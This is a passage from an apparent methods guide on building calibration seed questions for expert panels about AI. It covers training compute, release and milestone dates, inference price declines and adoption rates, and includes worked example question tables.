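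For older models, including reinforcement learning makes little difference to a compute estimate. DeepSeek-R1's additional training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as the training of V3. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early reasoning models used between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. The share has probably grown. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months, though not for much more than a year. Anyone writing a question about a recent reasoning model's training compute therefore has to specify whether the figure includes reinforcement learning.

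Epoch AI's database adds the compute of any earlier model that a developer used as a component to the new model's total, but it records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts V3 and R1 as one model because R1 did not require a new pre-training run. An expert who counts only the training added to V3 to make R1 and one who counts all the training behind R1 would give estimates that differ by a factor of about 20, and both could defend their answers.

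Synthetic data raises a similar problem when a large model generates training text for a smaller one. Suppose the small model's own training took 10²⁵ FLOP and the large model's took 2 × 10²⁶. The small model's training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own training counts, and 21 times as much if the large model's training counts too. Epoch AI raises this question but does not settle it.

The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks, so the term needs a legal definition. According to a recital of the Act, it covers the computation used to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In the example above, this adds the compute that the large model used to write the text. The recital does not mention exploratory experiments. Under the European Commission's 2025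 guidelines, developers can estimate compute by counting operations or from chip time, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The two results for Llama 3.1 405B would meet that standard.

The European definition could suit a panel whose target questions concern the Act, but an organiser would struggle to find recorded answers for it because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for synthetic data. For most seeds, the most practical definition counts only the final pre-training run, since the number of parameters and tokens determines that run's compute.

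Prediction markets have faced the same difficulty. *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* resolves according to OpenAI's own figure or, if there is none, the first credible estimate in a linked database. The rule limits the effect of later revisions, but somebody still has to decide what "credible" means. One participant extrapolated from Grok 3 and predicted about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used much less because OpenAI changed its training method. If the answer were known, a seed question on GPT-5's compute could have shown which experts had allowed for such a change.

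Counts of models above a compute threshold are uncertain because the estimate for each model is uncertain. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in its 2025 list, including eight without a specific estimate, and found another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The true number of publicly known models above the threshold could therefore have been from about 33 to 55. A question about the length of Epoch AI's list on a given date has an exact answer, but that answer depends partly on how thoroughly Epoch AI searched.

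### Choosing models for seed questions

The best models for seed questions are those whose developers published the parameter count and the number of training tokens. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence for each model, and are meant for questions about how much compute the developer actually used.

| Rank | Models | Basis of the figure | Suggested 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
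| 1 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B | Published parameters and tokens | Within about 30% |
| 2 | Inflection-2 | One rounded figure from the developer | Within a factor of 2, in case it counted operations differently |
| 3 | Grok 3, Grok 4 | Company statements about hardware | Within a factor of 3 |
| 4 | GPT-4 | Leaked hardware details | Within a factor of 3 if the leak is right |
| 5 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Benchmark scores | Within a factor of 5 |
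| Unsuitable | GPT-4.5, GPT-5, most closed models from 2026 | Conflicting estimates or none | None |

Only the models in the first two rows are suitable for questions about actual training compute. A recorded answer that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction is about as uncertain as an expert's 90% range for a well-known model, which might span a factor of ten. More than 10% of the recorded answers would then fall outside even a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges. For the models in the next three rows, the organisers can instead ask what Epoch AI's estimate was on a given date.

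The compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B has the best evidence, but Meta publicised the figure and some specialists will remember it. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is less well known. Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion in a final stage of continued pre-training, so the formula gives 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This agrees with Epoch AI's list.

| Field | Entry |
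|---|---|
| Question | Counting six operations per parameter per token, how much compute did Nvidia use to pre-train Nemotron-4 340B, including continued pre-training? Answer in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. |
| Recorded answer | 18 |
| Quantity and unit | Operations in the final pre-training run, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP; a multiplication and an addition count as two |
| Exact model or population | Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024; excludes post-training, synthetic data and experiments |
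| Who measured it | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's parameter and token counts |
| Source page | Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Vintage | The list as it stood on the day the organiser saved it |
| Tie-break rule | Use 18, not the 16 that results from leaving out continued pre-training |
| Answer uncertainty | 17–19, from rounding; 14–23 if the question asks for the compute actually used |

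The fixed unit means experts don't have to write exponents, where being off by one changes the answer tenfold. The saved copy matters because Epoch AI's changelog covers changes to the database's documentation but not revisions to individual entries. The model's name includes the number of parameters, so the experts mainly have to estimate how many tokens Nvidia used. Someone who has never seen the figure can still reason from the amount of text that developers were using in 2024, and can use the width of their range to show how uncertain they are.

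## Release dates and milestone dates

Release dates can be ambiguous, even though they look like firmer answers than compute estimates because companies publish them and rarely revise them. A model goes through several stages between the end of its training and general use, and people call most of them a "release". Milestones, such as the first gold-medal performance by an AI system in a competition, also require someone to judge that the event happened.

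### The stages of a release

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The main training run finishes | GPT-4, August 2022 |
| Announcement | The developer describes the model or shows results | o3, 20 December 2024 |
| Restricted preview | Selected outsiders can use the model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Programming-interface access | Software developers can build the model into their products | GPT-4, 6 July 2023, for all paying customers |
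| General availability | Anyone can use the model, often for a fee | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download the model's parameters | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 |

GPT-4's milestones span almost a year. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that the model finished training in August 2022. That month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour in early versions. The model launched publicly on 14 March 2023, according to LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT-4*. Developers had to request API access until 6 July, the date of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023). OpenAI later described March as the release and July as general availability.

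OpenAI's o3 changed between its announcement and its release. OpenAI showed the model on 20 December 2024 and, as Willison noted in a live commentary, invited outside researchers to apply for safety testing the same day. The company released o3 on 16 April 2025, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this was a different model. The released o3 could process images, had less computing time for each problem, and had extra training for chat and other products. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of ARC Prize's reasoning tests, within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. An organiser who pairs the December score with the April date is combining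 facts about two different models.

Some models have an announcement date but no release date. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while the model was still in training. Epoch AI nevertheless included it in its 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and noted that the compute estimate was preliminary.

The release date of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to determine. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which calls it "unreleased" although many partner organisations had already been using it for several weeks. Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations had access, and Anthropic had set a price for their later use but did not plan to make this model generally available. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds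 necessary to me*, also wrote that Anthropic had not released it.

Two months later, on 9 June, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the release of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as one of two configurations of a new model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The other configuration, Mythos 5, lacks those safeguards and is open only to a few trusted partners. The answer to "When did Anthropic release Claude Mythos?" could therefore be April or June, and a reasonable expert might say that Mythos Preview was never released.

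### The dates that databases and EU law use

Epoch AI's database of AI models has one date field, defined as the "publication, announcement, or release date". For o3, two dates 117 days apart fit this definition. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th as a placeholder, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. The first placeholder can be wrong by up to 16 days, and the second by up to about six months. Before using a date that falls on the 15th of a month or on 1 July, the organisers should confirm it on the developer's own page.

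The European Union's AI Act uses a different date. A company's obligations depend on when it places a general-purpose model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the exact day can matter because the obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before the obligations took effect.

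An announcement alone does not count as placing a model on the market, so Behemoth had no market placement date while it was still in training. But a restricted preview may count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include access through a programming interface and a copy installed on a customer's own computers among their examples, and they do not require public access. If one of Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview in the EU, the legal date could be earlier than the announcement. Even internal use can count if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Conversely, a model that its developer first offers only in the United States gets a later date in the EU than in Epoch AI's database.

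The guidelines also treat versions differently than ARC Prize does. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts anything the same company later develops from that run as the same model. If the two versions of o3 came from one pre-training run, they would be a single model under this reading. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

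Regulators may learn of a model well before the public does. A company should estimate training compute before it starts the large pre-training run, and if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. For a model like GPT-4, which took months to train and months more to test, the notification could come more than half a year before the launch. The notification date would make a poor seed question, though, unless the Commission published it.

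### Milestones that need a judge

A milestone date depends on the stage of release and on a judgment about whether the milestone was reached. That judgment can vary considerably even when the marking scheme is clear, as with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems and a maximum of 42 points.

| Year | System | Result | Who judged it |
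|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini | 35 points | IMO graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | Former medallists engaged by OpenAI |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 points | Submitted to the IMO organisers |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 points | Took part at the organisers' invitation |
| 2026 | Four other companies' models | 42 points | An investor who ran them himself |

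The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reported that both AI systems solved five of the six problems in 2025. In SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), Google cites the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming its score. He also said that the graders had found the solutions clear and precise, according to The Express Tribune's *Human mathematicians best AI in competition*. OpenAI's proofs may have been just as good, but people chosen by the company graded them. Google is therefore the answer to a question about the first "official" gold-level result, while OpenAI, which published its score earlier, is the answer to one about the first announced result.

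The perfect scores of July 2026 raise other questions of definition. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP story in The Standard, the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, had to submit solutions within a time limit, and could not help their systems during the test. The story presents Huawei and Xiaohongshu together as the first companies to announce perfect scores.

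Other reports each credit a single company with the first perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they disagree on which one. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, credits Huawei and dates the achievement to 21 July. Huawei's entry was an agent built for the contest, and it could use outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. If the milestone requires a general-purpose model without such tools, Huawei's entry does not qualify.

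The question should also specify who must do the grading. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. These runs are good evidence that several models could solve the problems, but they would not satisfy a question that requires the IMO's own grading.

These disputes have little effect on a date question, because the contest takes place once a year and the answer falls in the same week of July whichever company came first. A condition that excludes a whole year's results can change the answer much more. In 2024, Google's system reached a silver-medal score by solving four problems, but it took two to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Applying the time limit therefore moves the first medal-level performance by an AI system from 2024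 to 2025.

Forecasting platforms have to write such conditions years in advance. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a question about when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. One requirement is that the system can pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". Another is a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Forecasters have argued over whether existing language models already meet these conditions. Nobody ever won the silver prize, and the Loebner contest was last held in 2019, so forecasters have to guess what its judges would have accepted. The limit on training data is a bigger problem because outsiders cannot check it for a closed model. If a model was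 trained on much of the public internet, its training data probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so on a strict reading it could fail this requirement even with every answer correct.

Elicitation organisers have an advantage over Metaculus because they write their seed questions after the event. They can choose a milestone on which an official body has published a verdict, and discard any that two informed people date differently.

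### Why dates make awkward percentile questions

Many AI specialists remember when famous models came out, which can greatly inflate their information scores. Suppose the experts' answers for one model's release date span 1,000 days. An expert who remembers the month might give a 90% range of 28 days, which gives an information score of about 2.9 if it lies in the middle of the span. An expert who has to estimate the date from the pace of earlier releases might give a range of 360 days and score about 0.6. The first expert scores more than four times as high on that question because they followed the news.

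An expert who remembers the month of a release also has almost nothing left to be uncertain about. Someone who knows that GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but not on which day, could reasonably give March 2, March 16 and March 30 as their percentiles. The recorded answer, March 14, falls between the first two. If OpenAI had launched the model three days later, the answer would have fallen into the next bin, although the expert would have known just as much about AI. Over many such seeds, the calibration score would measure how well experts spread their guesses across a calendar month.

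Another weakness of milestone dates is that asking for one reveals that the milestone has been reached. Experts who are asked "When did an AI system first get a perfect score at the IMO?" can tell that one has, so they no longer have to consider whether it might have taken another ten years. That is the main uncertainty in most target questions about future milestones. Past milestone dates also test experts only on milestones that were reached, because those that people expected by now but that have not happened have no date to ask about.

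Dates match the format of the target questions for a panel on AI timelines. But such a panel would do better with milestones that are likely to resolve within a few months, with outcomes judged by someone the organisers have named in advance.

### Intervals and counts

An organiser can keep a question's subject but remove most of its reliance on memory by asking for the time between two events. For example, few people who remember GPT-4's launch also remember when its API opened to every paying customer, but an expert can reason about the gap from the chip shortage, developer demand and the length of earlier waiting lists.

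Both ends of the interval need an exact day. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but the system card does not give the day, so the time until launch was between 195 and 225 days. Both events should also concern the same model. OpenAI changed o3 between demonstrating it and releasing it, so the 117 days between those events do not measure how long the company took to prepare one finished model for the public. The 63 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the launch of Fable 5 have the same problem.

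The opening of GPT-4's API is a better end point, provided the question specifies which customers got access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, access opened on 6 July to existing customers with a record of payments, and new developers had to wait until later that month.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many days after the public launch of GPT-4 did OpenAI open the model's programming interface to all existing paying customers? |
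| Recorded answer | 114 |
| Quantity and unit | Days from 14 March to 6 July 2023, not counting the first day |
| Exact model or population | The first version of GPT-4; not GPT-4 Turbo |
| Who measured it | The organiser, by subtracting one published date from the other |
| Source page | LifeArchitect.ai's page on GPT-4 for the launch; OpenAI's announcement of general availability and SiliconANGLE's report for the end date |
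| Vintage | All three pages as they stood on the day the organiser saved them |
| Tie-break rule | Use the opening to existing paying customers, not the later opening to new developers |
| Answer uncertainty | None for this wording; 114–139 days if the question says "all developers" |

The organisers should not use several intervals that share an event. If OpenAI had launched GPT-4 a month later, the time from training to launch would have been longer and the time from launch to general access probably shorter, so the two answers are not independent.

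The other alternative is to ask how many events happened in a period. These questions draw on an expert's sense of the pace of the whole field, and hardly anyone remembers the total. But ambiguity about release dates makes every count ambiguous too. Epoch AI's 2025 list has eight OpenAI models above 10²⁵ FLOP. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had announced six of them but released only five to the public, because o3 was still a preview.

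A difference of one matters when the count is small. Suppose an expert gives 5, 6 and 8 as percentiles for the number of OpenAI models. An answer of 6 falls inside the expert's range, but an answer of 5 ties with the lowest percentile and falls in the bottom bin. Counts of a few dozen mostly avoid this problem, because experts' percentiles will usually be several units apart.

The organisers also need to wait after the period ends before saving the list of models, or it will be incomplete. Epoch AI says that it generally adds major models within two weeks of their release and finds others later in literature reviews.

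The full Epoch AI list of 33 models is suitable for the count, and its oldest entry, GPT-4, is a natural start for the period. However, the list is not entirely consistent about leaving out fine-tuned versions. It has separate entries for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. One or two debatable entries out of 33 will seldom change which bin the answer falls in.

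| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | A research group searched developers' releases, leaderboards and popular downloads for AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. How many did it find that developers had disclosed between March 2023 and mid-2025? Count fine-tuned versions with the original model, and include models still in training. |
| Recorded answer | 33 |
| Quantity and unit | Number of models |
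| Exact model or population | Publicly disclosed models from any country, including video models |
| Who measured it | Epoch AI, which estimated the training compute of most of them |
| Source page | Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Vintage | The 2025 version with 33 entries, from a saved copy |
| Tie-break rule | Count the entries on the list, even if two of them may share a pre-training run |
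| Answer uncertainty | None for this wording; about 33–55 if the question asks how many such models really existed |

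## Inference prices and the cost of a fixed capability

People use "the price of AI" for three quantities. The list price is the price per million tokens that a company publishes for a named model. The task cost is the total cost of the tokens a model uses on a whole piece of work, such as one run of a benchmark. The capability-matched price is the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches a fixed level of performance on a given date. One of these can rise while another falls, so a seed question has to specify which one it covers.

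### What a list price leaves open

OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $60 per million output tokens, which it writes. A single combined price therefore depends on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens.

| Input to output | Calculation | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | (10 × $30 + $60) / 11 | $32.73 |
| 3:1 | (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 | $37.50 |
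| 1:1 | ($30 + $60) / 2 | $45.00 |
| Output only | $60 | $60.00 |

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at $37.50, the price for a 3:1 mix of input and output tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT explain in a LessWrong post that they also chose 3:1 because it is the standard at Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI prices. They found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so the mix affects the rate of decline as well as the price.

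Customers can also pay different rates for the same model. Providers charge less for cached tokens (input they have already processed and stored), about a tenth of the ordinary price according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They discount work sent in batches, and some charge extra for speed. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol costs twice the normal rate, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026). For models that anyone can download, other companies often charge much less than the developer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, describes a model with three prices on its release day: the developer's introductory rate, the price recorded by an aggregator, and the prices of resellers.

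The date matters less often, because developers tend to release a newer model rather than change the price of an existing one. Zhu followed individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that their list prices fell by only about 7% a year. But some price cuts are much larger. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, which lowered its 3:1 price from $2.25 to $0.45.

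### What customers pay

Ramp, a corporate spending platform, tracks the average price American businesses pay per million tokens. In September 2026 this was 48 cents for OpenAI's models and 90 cents for Anthropic's, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). In October, CodeReport Global gave the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, that averages $8 per million, about nine times the September average for Anthropic's models.

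Part of the gap exists because many customers use cheaper models than Opus. Caching can explain much of the rest. Suppose an agent uses a million tokens of Opus 5.5, of which 900,000 are cached, 75,000 are new input and 25,000 are output. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the input price, the bill is $0.36 for cached tokens, $0.30 for new input and $0.50 for output. The total of $1.16 is about a seventh of the 3:1 price.

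An average price can therefore fall even if every list price stays the same. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54% between late May and October, from $2.07 to less than $1. It attributes the recent declines to price cuts, a shift to cheaper models and the growing use of agents, which reread a lot of cached text.

Figures for prices paid should also include the date they were reported. Roytburg's September article gives the peak of Ramp's series as $1.15 in March, while Phillips's October article gives it as $1.22 in late February. Ramp may have revised its data, or the articles may use different averages. Either way, an organiser can use these figures only in a question about what Ramp reported on a given date.

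### What a task costs

The cost of a task is the number of tokens used multiplied by their price, and the number of tokens depends heavily on how much the model reasons. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested language models on a set of robot tasks. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate by 14.6 percentage points and added about $0.90 to the cost of each attempt. Gemini 4 Argon already succeeded on most tasks, and more reasoning raised its success rate by only 2.3 points while adding $1.30 per attempt, which more than doubled the cost. Costs rose because the models wrote more at each step and took more steps, rereading the whole attempt so far each time. A question about task cost therefore has to specify the reasoning effort as well as the model and the scaffold.

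Token use can fall quickly too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2, at low effort, needed about 5 million that December. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6 but cost fell only by a factor of about 3, because GPT-5.2's output tokens were almost three times as expensive. Someone who compared only list prices would have wrongly concluded that this level of mathematical performance had become more expensive.

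The cost of using the best available model, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the top models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### How to calculate a capability-matched price

The analyst first chooses a benchmark and a minimum score s. At each date t, the capability-matched price P(t) is the lowest price among the models on sale that score at least s. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of this price:

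ln P(t) = a − bt

With t in years, the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated this factor for 21 performance levels on six benchmarks, using average token prices that weight input to output 3:1. One level was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The table lists each model that set a new low price for reaching that level.

| Release | Model | Score (%) | Price ($ per million tokens) | Fitted price ($) |
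|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33 | 37.50 | 53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 15.00 | 4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36 | 6.00 | 1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The fitted price falls from $53.03 to $0.08 in 1.75 years. Epoch AI reports this as a factor of about 40 per year, which is (53.03 / 0.08)^(1/1.75). The actual first and last prices, $37.50 and $0.12, give a factor of only about 27 per year. Both rates are reasonable summaries of the same six prices.

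The choice of threshold can matter even more. Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33% on 198 questions, with a standard error of 3.3 points. If it had answered two fewer questions correctly, it would have missed the threshold, and the lowest price at the end of March 2024 would have been $6.00 instead of $0.50. A later correction to the benchmark could also move a model across the threshold.

A price table can also pair a model's release date with a later price. In their LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues used the prices that Artificial Analysis showed in 2025, even for models released much earlier. Before using such a table, the organisers should check each price against the developer's price page from the time of release.

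An analyst can use the cost of the whole task instead of the token price. METR (2026) defines an "expenditure at fixed score" as the smallest amount an agent must spend to reach a target score. This measure accounts for token use, but it is undefined for an agent that never reaches the target.

### Why estimates of the decline differ

Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year across its 21 performance levels. The 900 comes from GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, which had data on four models over seven months. The lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in that time, a factor of about 63, and the fitted line extends that pace to a full year, though no price fell 900-fold. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The slowest declines were at older levels, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where the data cover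 19 months.

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token price. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted one equation per benchmark:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂t

Here s is the model's score as a fraction, and the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The estimated factor was 5.3 for GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 for a set of mathematics contest problems (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost might not have fallen at all. The paper summarises the decline as 5 to 10 times a year.

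They give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. First, reasoning models use more tokens. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a newer one costs $1 per million but uses 5,000. The token price has fallen tenfold, but the cost of an answer has only halved, from 1 cent to half a cent. Second, their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, so the data miss the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Third, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI, so their estimates are less likely to rest on only four models.

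The estimates also differ partly because Epoch AI fitted a separate line for each level, while the main estimates of Gundlach and colleagues combine all levels. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into score ranges, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Epoch AI has since switched to task costs too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's new estimates of the cost per question at a fixed score on five benchmarks. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by a factor of 75 a year, and two years later the rate had slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year. This helps to explain why Epoch AI's 2025 study found such different rates for new and old performance levels.

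Their main example shows how easily a seed question based on such figures could go wrong. They estimate that o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question, and that Luna later did the same for $0.0004. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but that is when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. Luna's price also depends on the date. If the $0.0004 reflects the July price cut, each question would have cost $0.002 before it.

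Zhu used a broader measure, the list price per token at constant capability across all models on sale, and found a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89). All of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Adding August 2026, when the source of the price data changed, raises the logarithmic estimate to 0.73. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data lowers it to 0.34, although the ranking of the models hardly changes.

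| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual factor of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens of the cheapest model above a score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9–900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, for the most cost-effective models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10 |
| Roodman and Bye | An answer from the cheapest model at a fixed score | About 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

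Zhu also looked for a decline in price per completed task but could not establish one. Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so this result does not refute Epoch AI's figure.

### Three price seeds

A list price is a firm answer if the question specifies the model, seller, date and mix of tokens. A task cost is firm if somebody recorded the tokens used and the question specifies the price to apply. A capability-matched price is a researcher's estimate, since it depends on the benchmark, the threshold and the models the researcher included. Its annual rate of decline is even less firm because it also depends on the period and the fitted line. An organiser who wants to ask about the rate should ask what a particular study found.

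| Field | List price | Task cost | Capability-matched price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What was Anthropic's list price for Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, counting three input tokens for each output token? | In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. At $10 per million output tokens, what would GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort have cost for the same score that December? | In March 2023, the cheapest model that scored at least 33% on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens, at three input tokens for each output token. What did the cheapest such model cost in early February 2025? |
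| Recorded answer | 0.50 | 50 | 12 |
| Quantity and unit | US dollars per million tokens | US dollars for all the output tokens used | US cents per million tokens |
| Exact model or population | Claude 3 Haiku, standard service, without discounts | GPT-5.2 at low effort, on the original version of FrontierMath | Models in Epoch AI's price table; the answer is Phi 4 |
| Who measured it | Anthropic set the price; Epoch AI calculated the 3:1 figure | Epoch AI counted the tokens; the organiser set the price | Epoch AI |
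| Source page | Epoch AI's price table, checked against Anthropic's price page | Epoch AI's article on the inference cost burden | Epoch AI's price table |
| Vintage | Both pages, from saved copies | The article as it stood on the day the organiser saved it | The 2025 table, from a saved copy |
| Tie-break rule | Use Anthropic's own price, not a reseller's | Use the stated $10, not OpenAI's price | Use the actual price, not the fitted one |
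| Answer uncertainty | None for this wording | 45–55, from rounding | None for Epoch AI's table; about 7–13 for all models on sale |

The second question fixes the price so that it tests only what experts know about token use. The third avoids the problem with Claude 3 Haiku's score, because Phi 4 scored 53%, far above the threshold. The third question's wider range allows for a few cheaper models, priced as low as 7 cents, that Epoch AI's table lists for other benchmarks but not for this one. Without Phi 4, the answer would be 13 cents.

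A panel probably needs only one capability-matched seed question. Phi 4's price is the final price at nine of Epoch AI's 21 levels, so several questions drawn from that table could all have the same answer.

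## Adoption and usage statistics

An AI adoption rate depends on whether the population is firms, workers, adults or accounts, and on what counts as use. A firm can count as a user because someone there used AI in the past two weeks, because it paid an AI company last month, or because an executive reports that it uses AI. Analysts also choose whether to weight all firms equally or give larger firms more weight. For the United States at the end of 2025, these choices produced published rates from 18% to 78%.

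### Four rates for one country

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from November and December 2025. The table adds the December figure from *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by Ramp, a corporate spending platform.

| Source | Share of what | What counts as use | Date | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
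| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms, each counted once | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Firms, weighted by number of employees | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | November 2025 | 78 |
| Ramp AI Index | Businesses that use Ramp | The business paid for an AI product or service that month | December 2025 | 46.6 |
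| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | The worker uses generative AI, which produces text or other content, for work | November 2025 | 41 |

The consulting firm McKinsey reports an even higher rate, but its survey is global and so has no row here. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* gives 88% for summer 2025, and *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) gives nearly nine in ten. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the 2026 survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which does not correct for firm size.

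McKinsey has also loosened its definition of adoption. In 2017, when it reported 20% adoption, a company had to use AI in a core part of the business or at scale. Since 2020, a company has only had to adopt AI in one function. The rise from 20% to 88% therefore reflects both growth in adoption and the looser definition.

### What weighting can explain

Let uᵢ be 1 if firm i uses AI and 0 if it does not, and let eᵢ be its number of employees. With N firms, the two common rates are:

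firm-weighted rate = Σ uᵢ / N

employment-weighted rate = Σ eᵢuᵢ / Σ eᵢ

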